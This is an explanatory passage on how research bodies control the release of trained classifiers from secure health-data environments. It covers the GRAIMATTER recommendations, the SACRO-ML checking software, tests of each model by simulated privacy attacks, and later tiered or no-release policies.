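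The broadest search for safe settings came from GRAIMATTER, a UK project on releasing classifiers from secure environments. For DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), the project team ran more than a million experiments on health data, covering decision trees, random forests, XGBoost, AdaBoost, logistic regression and SVMs, including a differentially private SVM. The team concluded that the vulnerability of a given classifier on a given dataset "cannot be prospectively determined", so staff have to test each classifier by attacking it before release.

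This is consistent with Preen and Smith, who predict only which settings are worse than others. The GRAIMATTER team also accepts that some settings typically lead to leaky classifiers, but argues that nobody can know in advance that the rest are safe.

For some classifiers, the recommendations include a rule that applies before training. Researchers should learn at the start of a project that they can't take out standard k-nearest neighbours or SVM models, because both contain training records. For neural networks with enough weights to memorise records, the recommendations call for differential privacy or strong precautions against overfitting. For ensembles such as forests, staff should check both the individual trees and the whole ensemble, because either can be unsafe when the other is safe.

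The team also recommends comparing the size of the classifier's file with the size of the training data. The standard function for logistic regression in the programming language R, `glm()`, saves the training data in the model file by default. The file for a model with 17 weights can therefore contain the whole training table, even though querying the model would reveal almost nothing.

*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes SACRO-ML, software that applies such advice. Researchers use modified versions of the usual training functions for decision trees, random forests, SVMs and neural networks. The software compares their settings with limits that the secure environment keeps in a file, such as a minimum leaf size or a limit on ε, and warns them before training if the settings fall outside those limits. It also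 detects when someone trains a classifier with risky settings and then changes the recorded settings without retraining. In one sample report, SACRO-ML recommends against releasing a classifier because its minimum leaf size is 1, below the recommended minimum of 5.

After training, the software attacks the classifier with LiRA and with a worst-case attack that learns from the classifier's outputs for its actual training records. No outsider would have those records, but once a classifier is public, nobody can control which attacks people try on it.

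More recent guidance sorts classifiers by what they contain or produce. *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025) recommends that classifiers which store records leave the research environment only if the training data is anonymous, or else stay behind a system that controls queries. For some other groups of classifiers, according to the guide, the risk can be estimated only by simulating attacks. Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How to safely RELEASE-AI models*, propose tiers of checks that depend on how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would do.

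Some operators of secure research environments don't try to tell safe models from risky ones. UK LLC (2025), which runs an environment for population health research, never lets an AI model out, whatever its type or purpose. Researchers can share their code with others inside the environment, who can retrain the model there.
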